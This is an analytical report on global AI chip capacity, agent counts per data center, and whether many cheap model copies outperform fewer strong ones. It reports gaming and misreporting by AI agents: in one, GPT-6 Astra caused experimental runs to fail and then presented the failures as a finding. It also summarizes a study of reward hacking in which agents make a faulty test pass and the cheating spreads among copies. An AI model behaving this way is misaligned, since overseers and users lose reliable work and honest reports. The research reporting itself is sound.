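Nvidia published the best-known results on its developer blog. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, its GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip and 61,400 per megawatt, while the previous-generation H200 served 1.4 per chip and 2,600 per megawatt. Nvidia labels these as results at 30 tokens per second, which is not one of the three speeds that Artificial Analysis lists. The blog post gives the speeds as 30, 100 and 300, while Nvidia's main announcement refers to 20 and 60. The post may have used an earlier version of the benchmark.

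The number of agents depends heavily on the speed threshold. Callahan (2026), in *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark*, reports 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 20 tokens per second. That is about 50% more agents than at 30 tokens per second, but each runs a third slower. Multiplying agents by speed gives about 1.8 million tokens per second per megawatt in both cases, so the extra agents don't increase the total work done. Artificial Analysis has since stopped using the number of agents as its main result and now plots total throughput against speed per agent.

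The comparison between the two chips needs more caution. The GB300 served 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200, but only 24 times as many per megawatt because it draws more power. Nvidia's engineers tuned the GB300 system, whereas Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and warned that it might have more room for improvement. The choice of model also matters, since Quilici and colleagues found that the H200 could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro reasonably well to a small number of users but didn't have enough memory for many.

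The gap grows with model size. Nvidia reports that, on the AgentX sessions, the GB300 produces up to 15 times as many tokens per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of an eight-chip B200 server. Quilici and colleagues found that the model did not fit on one. It takes up only 7 percent of the 20.7 terabytes in a rack of 72 GB300s, which work together as a single system.

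### An index of agent capacity

A benchmark covers only the chips that someone has tested. To estimate the capacity of all AI chips, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which models how many agent requests each type of chip could serve at once.

According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6 times in a year"), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each session has 262,000 tokens in its cache and that each request adds about 1,000 new ones. Under those conditions, one GB300 has the capacity of eight H200s, although its lead in peak 8-bit calculation speed is much smaller. This eightfold advantage is far below the 41-fold advantage in Nvidia's results. The index doesn't account for how well engineers have tuned the software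 for each chip, which probably explains part of the difference.

In November 2026, Li applied the index to estimates of every AI chip sold. Agent capacity grew an estimated 4.6-fold (90 percent interval 4.2 to 5.1) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. An average unit of compute could therefore serve about 77 percent more agents than a year earlier.

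Most of the gain came from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300 and their rack versions, the GB200 and GB300. By mid-2026 these chips made up half of the world's peak 8-bit compute but 73 percent of its capacity to run agents. For the same peak compute, a Blackwell chip could run about 2.7 times as many agents as the average of all other chips. Two companies with the same total in H100-equivalents could differ by that much in how many agents they can run because one bought its chips later.

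The index describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the real throughput was about half of what the index predicted. This does not necessarily affect the 4.6-fold growth, because a shortfall that was the same on every chip would cancel out. But an agent count based on the index would be too high, and the number in practice would be perhaps half as large.

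Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the whole stock. The next generation will probably bring a smaller jump, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin chip scores 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index.

Nvidia reports that Vera Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt, a figure SemiAnalysis has yet to review. But Nvidia measured this at 160 tokens per second per user. A GB300 can probably serve very few sessions at that speed, so even a moderately better chip will look many times better. The 2.2 figure is a more useful guide for an operator who wants to run as many agents as possible at ordinary speeds.

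### A one-gigawatt site

Suppose a company has a one-gigawatt data center, about the size of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The company has filled its data center with GB300s, all of which run agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

It would be a mistake to multiply Nvidia's 61,400 agents per megawatt by 1,000. The result, 61 million, would assume that every watt goes to the chips and their memory. Nvidia's two figures for the GB300 imply that each chip drew about 0.94 kilowatts during the test. The power a site needs for each chip is much higher. SemiAnalysis runs its benchmark on about two megawatts for a little over 1,000 chips, or just under two kilowatts each. Many of those are older chips that use less power than a GB300, and a large site also needs some power in reserve, so 2.5 kilowatts per chip is a reasonable assumption:

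1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.5 kilowatts per chip = 400,000 chips

400,000 chips × 0.94 kilowatts = about 375 megawatts of chip power

375 megawatts × 61,400 agents per megawatt = 23 million agents

At two kilowatts per chip the site would run 29 million agents, and at three kilowatts 19 million.

These agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools, such as programs that compile code. If a typical reply has 413 tokens, as in the AgentX sessions, an agent takes 14 seconds to write it at 30 tokens per second. It then waits about a second for a tool and up to ten seconds for the next reply to begin. At any moment, roughly one million of the 23 million agents would be waiting for a tool. The site would need enough processors to run all of those jobs, powered from the same gigawatt.

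Adjusting for weekly working hours, 168 for an agent and 40 for an employee, gives:

23 million agents × 168 ÷ 40 = 97 million full-time workers

That figure doesn't reflect how much an agent gets done in an hour. At 30 tokens per second, an agent writes at most 108,000 tokens an hour. If DeepSeek V4 Pro needs as many tokens for an hour of human work as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks (100,000 to a million), the site does the work of 10 million to 104 million full-time employees on tasks the model can do. With the full ten-second delay before every reply, the agents would write only 56 percent of the time, and the range would fall to between 6 million and 58 million.

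Even the low end is close to the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI a year earlier. If its agents never had to wait, the site would produce 60 trillion tokens a day, about three times the estimate for OpenAI. Its output would be higher because its chips are newer and all of them serve agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro also needs little compute for its size. It uses 49 billion parameters per token, just below the range of 50 to 300 billion that Epoch AI guessed for GPT-5.

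Changing one assumption at a time gives these counts for the same site:

| Change | Agents at the site |
|---|---|
| None | 23 million |
| 20 tokens per second instead of 30 | 34 million |
| 60 tokens per second | at most 11.5 million |
| 262,000 tokens of context in every session | about 8 million |
| A million tokens of context in every session | about 2 million |
| A model that needs twice the calculation and memory per token | about 11.5 million |
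| H200 chips instead of GB300s | about 1 million |

Slowing the agents to 20 tokens per second lets the data center run 11 million more of them but doesn't increase total output. Speeding them up to 60 tokens per second at least halves the number of agents, and total output probably falls too, because smaller batches waste more of the memory bandwidth. A company might still choose the higher speed if it needs results the same day.

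The counts for long contexts come from the B300 server in the AgentX tests, whose eight chips could hold 43 million tokens. A full rack could hold somewhat more per chip because it can spread one copy of the parameters over more chips. Operators can also save space by moving the caches of idle sessions to slower memory, which adds delay, or by having the agents summarize their earlier work and drop the full text, which may lose information they need later.

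The row for a larger model is probably closer to the number of agents a frontier developer could run at the site. Quilici and colleagues put Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5, which would make Fable 5 considerably larger than DeepSeek V4 Pro. A larger model may need fewer tokens to finish a job, so the amount of work done at the site may fall less than the number of agents.

The H200 row assumes that the same 375 megawatts reach the chips. With this model, the older site would run one agent for every 24 at the newer one. Owners of older chips have a good reason to use a smaller model, which would leave more of the H200's memory free for sessions and should narrow the gap.

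## How many agents the world's chips could run by the end of 2027

Multiplying the number of chips by the number of agents each can run works for the whole world as well as for one site, given an estimate of how many chips the world has. In October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips made from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the best models of the day, or almost two billion using a model that needs less compute.

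### Counting chips by their memory

Li and Bye started from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. They calculated how many GB300s this memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents that one GB300 can run. Counting memory is sensible because it limits how many chips anyone can make. The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that the memory maker Micron expects memory shortages to worsen in 2027 and 2028.

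Working backwards from the result for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a rough number of GPUs. Nvidia reported 57.5 agents per GB300 with that model:

1.9 billion agents ÷ 57.5 agents per GPU = 33 million GPUs

The estimate of 33 million GPUs is a reconstruction, not Epoch AI's figure, and it depends on which test result Li and Bye used. At 20 tokens per second instead of 30, a GB300 runs about 86 agents, which would lower the estimate to 22 million GPUs. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, as in the one-gigawatt example, 22 to 33 million GPUs would need 55 to 83 gigawatts.

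Another Epoch AI estimate suggests this figure is about right. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips in 2026 and that the number was doubling roughly every nine months. If the 20 million refers to the middle of the year, the total would reach 80 million by the end of 2027. Many of those chips would be weaker than a GB300, so the total could plausibly provide as much computing power as 22 to 33 million GB300s.

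But chips with the same amount of memory can run very different numbers of agents. AMD's MI355X has as much HBM as a GB300, yet in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, a server with eight MI355Xs ran only 3,551 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, about 1/26 as many as the GB300, according to Forkast, a news site. Artificial Analysis built that system itself, and AMD's engineers could probably improve on it. Much of the world's HBM goes into chips other than the GB300. Nvidia's B300 and GB300 together supplied about 47 percent of the world's capacity to run agents in mid-2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, and Google's TPUv7 about 14 percent. Nvidia's next generation, which should run more agents per chip than the GB300, may make up for some of the weaker chips in 2027.

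### What a top-tier agent costs in cheap ones

Li and Bye mostly give their results in working hours. Since one nonstop agent works the hours of 4.2 employees, dividing by 4.2 gives the number of concurrent agents:

| Model | Full-time workers with the same hours | Concurrent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Top models | 140–700 million | 33–167 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 billion | 1.9 billion |

Stewart gives slightly different rounded figures for the top models, 30 to 170 million agents and 140 to 720 million workers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the most demanding model in the comparison, and the world's chips could run 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents. If there are 22 to 33 million GPUs, each could run between one and three of them.

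Both rows assume the same hardware, so dividing one by the other gives the price of a top-tier agent in cheap agents:

1.9 billion ÷ 167 million = 11

1.9 billion ÷ 33 million = 57

The compute needed to run one top-tier agent could instead run between 11 and 57 DeepSeek agents. For Fable 5 alone, the range is 32 to 63. Errors in the number of GPUs don't affect these ratios, but errors in the number of agents per GPU do. The latter are likely to be larger for the top models, since their developers don't publish the designs.

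The gap in customer prices was smaller in May 2026, when a million output tokens cost $4 from Kimi K2.6 and 7.5 times as much from GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guessed that half of GPT-5.5's price was profit margin and that Kimi K2.6 sold at close to cost, so GPT-5.5 probably cost closer to four times as much to serve. Li and Bye compared different models, and Fable 5 is probably much more expensive to run than GPT-5.5 was. But the smaller gap is a reason not to treat 57 as a general exchange rate between good and cheap models.

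The ratio also compares running time, not work done. If a Fable 5 agent takes one hour to finish a job that takes a DeepSeek agent 40 hours, the two use about the same amount of hardware time. The usefulness of the 1.9 billion figure depends mostly on whether DeepSeek agents can finish such jobs at all.

### How many chips would serve agents

The US has about 100 million knowledge workers, according to the estimate Li and Bye use. The low end of their range for the number of agents running top models is 40 percent higher than this, and the high end is seven times as large. But this range assumes that every chip runs agents around the clock.

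Much of the hardware is used for things other than running agents. Epoch AI concluded in a separate study that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and frontier developers use a large part of their share for training and experiments. Li and Bye assume in their revenue estimate that only 20 percent of the compute serves paying customers.

They also warn that data center construction could delay the chips. Memory that leaves the factory in late 2027 still has to go into a chip, and the chip has to go into a building with enough power. Even a short delay matters a lot when the stock is growing fast, because so many of the chips are new. Epoch AI estimates that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave only 55 percent of the chips running on the planned date.

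The table applies these adjustments to the top models:

| Assumption | Full-time workers with the same hours |
|---|---|
| Every chip serves agents | 140–700 million |
| 44 percent do, the share OpenAI probably used for inference in 2025 | 62–308 million |
| 20 percent do | 28–140 million |
| 20 percent do, and construction runs six months late | 15–77 million |

In the last row, the agents would work fewer hours than US knowledge workers. They would still be a very large workforce, but the headline comparison holds only if agents get a large share of the chips or the high end of the range is right.

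Money and politics could also cause delays. The five biggest builders of data centers (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) invested $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and analysts expect them to invest well over $1 trillion in 2027, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. All but Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in, so they need outside capital. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election where many candidates campaigned against data centers.

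### The forecast of a shortage

Five months before Li and Bye's estimate, their colleagues Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla concluded in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that the world might soon have too few chips. They estimated that the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 20 billion tokens per second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. These chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, but adding the rest would probably have raised the totals by only about half, since older chips are much worse at running agents.

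Emberson and Sevilla expected supply to grow 3.4-fold per year. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold, but calculation speed was growing at 3.4-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the pace. Dividing their totals by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed they considered acceptable, gives a number of agents that can be set beside Li and Bye's:

| Input per request | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Agents, end of 2025 | Agents, end of 2027, at 3.4-fold growth |
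|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million | 6.6 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million | 2 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million | 165 million |

The 25,000-token row almost exactly matches Li and Bye's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and it is the right row to compare because the tests of that model used inputs averaging 27,000 tokens. The close match is partly luck, because Emberson and Sevilla lowered their count by leaving out most of the world's chips and assuming that a chip processes the whole input again for every request. Even so, the two studies' supply estimates are far too close to explain why one warns of a shortage and the other of a possible glut, so the explanation has to come from demand.

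### How fast demand is growing

Emberson and Sevilla had no direct measure of how many tokens people would buy at current prices, so they used several substitutes. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second. Exponential View, a newsletter, put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. Both figures had been growing about tenfold per year, three times as fast as supply.

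Most of these tokens are input, which takes much less work per token than output. At eight input tokens per output token, the ratio Emberson and Sevilla assumed for Google, the world's 5 billion tokens per second would include about 550 million output tokens. The Blackwell chips alone could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with requests of that length. Even if demand kept growing tenfold per year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

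The case for an earlier shortage therefore rests on potential demand from programmers. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day, assuming 25 input tokens per output token. About 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the Blackwell chips could supply only 500 million per second.

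The high end of that range is hard to believe as an estimate of demand at 2026 prices. It assumes that all 14 million engineers spend Apple's maximum of $300 a day, and that they spend it on a cheap model. That would come to over $1 trillion a year, even counting only working days. Anthropic and OpenAI had a combined annualized revenue of about $105 billion in October 2026, according to figures Stewart gives. The Blackwell chips could meet demand at the low end, which is based on Meta's usage, even for the longest requests.

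Token counts can also grow much faster than the work behind them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, agents' token use grew 14-fold between February and August 2026. But Tom's Hardware reports that more than 85 percent of the agents' tokens were cached text that the models had already read, and that such tokens accounted for nearly all of the relative growth. If an agent's traffic rises from 100 tokens to 1,000 while the cached share rises from 50 to 85 percent, total tokens increase tenfold but new tokens only triple, from 50 to 150. The tenfold figure overstates how much more calculation the chips have to do, though it still matters because cached tokens take up scarce memory.

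Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth. Its *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicts that agents will raise token consumption 24-fold by 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year if that takes four years. Supply growing 3.4-fold a year would increase more than 130-fold over the same period.

### Why both forecasts could be right

Goldman Sachs nevertheless expected a chip shortage for the 12 to 18 months after May 2026, while chipmakers built new plants. Autumn prices fit that forecast. Amazon's cloud business raised its hourly price for an H100 from $5.19 to $5.97 between August and October, according to the blog essay *Is Compute the New Oil?*, although the chip came out in 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper. On Goldman's forecast, the shortage would end in the middle or second half of 2027, just as the last of Li and Bye's chips arrive, so the two Epoch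 AI forecasts could both come true, one after the other.

Li and Bye's concern about a glut comes from comparing what the chips could earn with projected revenue. Leading developers' revenues had been growing fivefold per year and at that rate would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Using 20 percent of the compute to serve paying customers at current prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, so customers spending $1 trillion would need only 4 to 8 percent of the compute.

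Li and Bye probably based the revenue range on Fable 5, because both that range and their estimate of 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents span a factor of two. In that case, each paid agent would bring in about $440,000 a year, or $50 for every hour it runs. At that rate, a full-time employee's hours would come to around $105,000 a year, a good professional salary in the US. Customers would need enough work worth $50 an hour to keep 6 to 12 million agents running day and night.

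The same calculation would have predicted a glut in 2026. By the middle of that year, the world had perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the agent capacity it would have at the end of 2027, depending on how much better the newer chips are. A fifth of that capacity should have earned $260 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, which is 2.5 to 13 times what Anthropic and OpenAI were earning in October. Yet chips were scarce enough that rental prices rose. Other companies' revenue explains some of the gap, but most of it probably exists because far fewer than 20 percent of the chips were serving top models to paying customers. So revenue well below Li and Bye's figure in 2027 would not prove that chips were idle.

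Li and Bye's assumption of current prices is also doubtful. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance fell about 47 percent per quarter over three years. At that rate, the price of 2026-quality work would fall about 24-fold over the five quarters to the end of 2027, from $50 an hour to around $2. Prices fall largely because each chip gets more done, so the same hardware could do many times more 2026-quality work than Li and Bye counted. If there weren't enough demand for all that work, developers would use the spare capacity to run larger models, provided customers would pay more for them.

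How much buyers would pay for agents depends on what the agents can finish, and so far an hour of an agent's work is often worth less than an hour of a person's. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, according to its *Publications*.

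## Many weaker copies against a few stronger ones

By Li and Bye's counts, the hardware that runs one agent on a top model could instead run 11 to 57 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whether that is a good trade depends on the task. The simplest case is a task that every copy attempts separately, with a reliable checker to test the answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is:

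1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose the top model succeeds half the time, and an attempt takes both models equally long. On the same hardware, the cheap copies would find a correct answer this often:

| Cheap model's chance per attempt | 11 attempts | 57 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 69% | 99.8% |
| 1 percent | 10% | 44% |
| 0.1 percent | 1% | 6% |

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, the weaker copies outperform the stronger ones even with 11 attempts. At 1 percent they fall slightly short at best, and at 0.1 percent they would need about 690 attempts to match the stronger ones.

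Real checkers make mistakes, and running more copies doesn't make up for them. Suppose the checker passes every correct answer and also 5 percent of the wrong ones. With the top model, 95 percent of the answers that pass are correct. That share falls to 69 percent for a model that succeeds one time in ten, and to 2 percent for one that succeeds one time in a thousand. Running more copies produces more answers that pass, but the share that are correct stays the same.

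Without a checker, the owner can let the copies vote, which works if the correct answer is the most common one. If 10 percent of the copies give the correct answer and 20 percent make the same mistake, a vote among a thousand copies will almost always pick the mistake.

Extra attempts rarely help a weaker model succeed at a long task where one wrong step causes failure. If the model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. A model that gets 95 percent of steps right finishes a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts, so 57 copies would almost never produce a success unless a checker could test every step.

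### What repeated attempts have achieved

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) provides the best-known evidence that repeated attempts help. In its experiment, an open-weight DeepSeek model tried to fix real bugs from public software projects. It fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt at each bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent in a single attempt, so repeated attempts alone let a weaker model beat a stronger one.

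If every attempt at every bug had stood a 15.9 percent chance of success, 250 attempts per bug would have fixed practically all of them. The model must have had little or no chance of fixing most of the other 44 percent. The result also relied on automatic tests to recognize a working fix. On tasks without such tests, Brown and colleagues found that voting and other common ways of picking an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

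The same arithmetic can make weaker models look too good at office work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, at least as well as a paid professional. Anthropic's Fable 5 did so on 15.8 percent of projects and its Opus 4.8 on 8.3 percent. If all projects were equally hard, two attempts by Opus 4.8 would succeed 15.9 percent of the time, about as often as one attempt by Fable 5. More likely, Opus 4.8 does some projects fairly reliably and would fail most of the others no matter how many times it tried.

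The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports an even larger price gap. Fable 5 fully solved only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, the best result of any model, and cost over $31 per task. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about $0.04 per task, so roughly 800 of its attempts cost as much as one by Fable 5. If the tasks were equally hard, DeepSeek V4 Flash could match Fable 5's result with 800 attempts per task and a success rate of one in 26,000 per attempt.

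But someone would have to find the one good answer. At ten minutes each, reading 800 answers takes 133 hours, and paying for that time would cost far more than the $31. Skimming wouldn't be enough, because the stronger models on this benchmark tended to meet the obvious requirements and miss details that a reader could catch only by combining several sources.

Epoch AI's staff did read the answers when they tested models on their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarizes the October 2026 round, in which six models worked on 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task with no human help.

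Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with work that met 65 percent of the requirements. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, since a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Stewart says open-weight models struggled even with clearly defined tasks.

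*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the employee standard in the November round either. This is strong evidence that having many agents isn't yet equivalent to having many employees, at least at a small research organization. It is weaker evidence about repeated attempts, because the October test used one try per task and so couldn't show how often the best of 20 tries would have been acceptable.

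Hong and colleagues also removed one task because it had become too easy. Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable basic chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Once a model is this reliable at a task, a company with more compute can do more of it.

### Teams on a fixed budget

Copies can also work together. Many studies have found that teams of agents beat a single agent, but the teams usually used more compute, so the comparisons were unfair. Several studies from late 2025 and 2026 correct for this.

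*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools, instructions and compute budget. The study covered 260 combinations of model, team structure and task set. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions and a coordinator can combine the results, the best kind of team did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

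Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 percent of the tasks, because the overhead of coordination then outweighed the remaining room for improvement. By the researchers' measure, teams of agents working independently amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a coordinator who checked the work. These tendencies have many exceptions, because the statistical model behind them explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance.

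Discussion among agents often adds less than the extra attempts do. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed nine studies, including one by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. In that study, a single attempt averaged 67.0 percent, and a simple vote among five agents scored 74.7 percent. When the same five agents then debated their answers, they used more compute and their score fell to 71.5 percent.

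Across the studies that allowed this comparison, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. The nine studies are not a random sample, since six began as skeptical audits, but other work with controlled budgets mostly agrees. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) found no significant difference at an equal number of model calls, and the team only tied when it had two to three times the compute.

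In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) offer a theoretical reason why a single agent can do as well as a team. If one agent already has all the information and uses it perfectly, messages from other agents can't add information and may lose some. In tests on three model families with equal reasoning budgets, a single agent matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent makes poor use of a long context, which is common in real projects.

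Some evidence favors teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared teams with a vote among separate attempts, using similar amounts of compute. Debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than the vote, and having models build on each other's answers scored 2.7 points higher. Both gains are far smaller than the effect of a better model on the freelance projects.

### Copies make the same mistakes

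The formula for repeated attempts assumes that the attempts are independent. Copies of one model share all their parameters, so if one copy fails at a problem, the next is likely to fail too. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites, with three runs per task. Fable 5.1 failed five of 63 runs, but three of those failures were on the same task. If the failures had been random, the chance of the model failing all three runs of any task would have been at most about 1 percent.

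Letting copies communicate can make the problem worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small Llama model debate exam questions for three rounds. All five then agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent for five copies that answered separately. An owner who treats agreement as a sign of quality would trust those answers most.

A simple model from the same paper explains when discussion helps. In each round, suppose a wrong agent switches to the correct answer with probability a, and a correct agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. The average accuracy then moves toward:

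a ÷ (a + b)

If agents talking to each other switch from wrong answers to right ones 30 percent of the time (a) and from right answers to wrong ones 10 percent of the time (b), their accuracy moves toward 75 percent. Talking therefore helps agents that start at 60 percent accuracy and hurts those that start at 90 percent. A reliable outside checker prevents this harm by blocking switches to wrong answers.

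Agents can also fail to share what they know. In another experiment, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence for a choice among four candidates. The team picked the right one 18.2 percent of the time, worse than guessing. A single copy with all the evidence was right 92.5 percent of the time and used about a thirtieth as many tokens. The model used was weak by 2026 standards, and better ones may share information more effectively.

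### Cheating spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents. In 17 experiments, agents were given programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong value that the test expected.

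When agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted if it had passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when working alone, 44 percent of agents cheated if they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

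Catching the cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Seeing a cheat probably shows an agent a method that works and also makes cheating seem acceptable.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. None of the code carried an accepted label. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, the share was 44 percent, compared with 2 percent among the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent of agents were cheating after three rounds.

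The habit carried over to new problems mainly when agents still remembered the conversation. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39 percent cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

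The experiments cover a narrow situation, since every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. The total of 20,111 agents counts each session once per round, and about 80 percent of those agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. The results depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

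Faulty tests are a problem for repeated attempts even if the copies never communicate. If each copy has a 7 percent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is about 50 percent with ten copies and over 99 percent with 100. Only a cheating copy's program passes every test, so an owner who keeps whatever passes will keep a program that cheats.

### Fewer copies that think longer

An owner can also use extra compute to let each copy think longer or make more attempts at its own plan before it answers. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) models this choice for yes-or-no questions that agents settle by voting. In this model, an agent's advantage over a coin flip grows with x^β, where x is the compute it receives.

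If the agents' errors are independent and each has only a small advantage, the strength of a vote grows with the square root of the number of agents. Dividing a fixed budget B among B ÷ x agents therefore gives:

strength of the vote ∝ √(B ÷ x) × x^β = √B × x^(β − ½)

Splitting a fixed amount of compute among more agents gives a better result when β is below one half and a worse one when β is above it. Replacing one agent with four that each get a quarter of the compute makes the result about 32 percent stronger if β is 0.3 and 24 percent weaker if β is 0.7. When agents share errors, each extra vote adds less, which favors using fewer agents.

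The best split can also change as the budget grows. *WybeCoder* (2026), a study of AI systems that write programs and prove them correct, tested when starting a second copy of a system works better than giving the first one more calls to the model. The second copy became the better choice at around 22 calls for an agent working step by step, and at around 1,200 for a system that divided the proof into parts. A system that makes good use of extra compute can use many more calls before adding copies becomes the better choice.

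The best-known result from a large budget is an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys, after about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 in usage costs. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million.

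That budget allowed longer thinking and more copies running at once. Several agents worked together, with occasional guidance from a researcher. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second agent found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. This exchange shows how a second copy can help, unlike the debates in which agents talked each other into mistakes.

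Anthropic spent about the same amount on a second project, in which Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The model wrote a billion tokens, which would take a single instance almost 11 months at 35 tokens per second. The project took little more than a week, so the model must have run in many parallel sessions.

This result doesn't imply that every model could achieve something similar with $100,000 of compute. Anthropic says that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. But it did not report giving a weaker model the same budget, so it is unclear from its account how much of the success came from Mythos Preview's ability and how much from the amount of work.

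### When numbers win

Much paid work consists of short, separate tasks that many models can already do. A company that has a million forms to process or support requests to answer gains little from a model that could also attack HAWK. On the Ruby on Rails tasks, the open-weight Kimi K3 passed 90 percent of runs and Fable 5.1 passed 92 percent. If a slightly higher success rate takes several times as much compute, the model that needs less compute will finish far more work on the same hardware.

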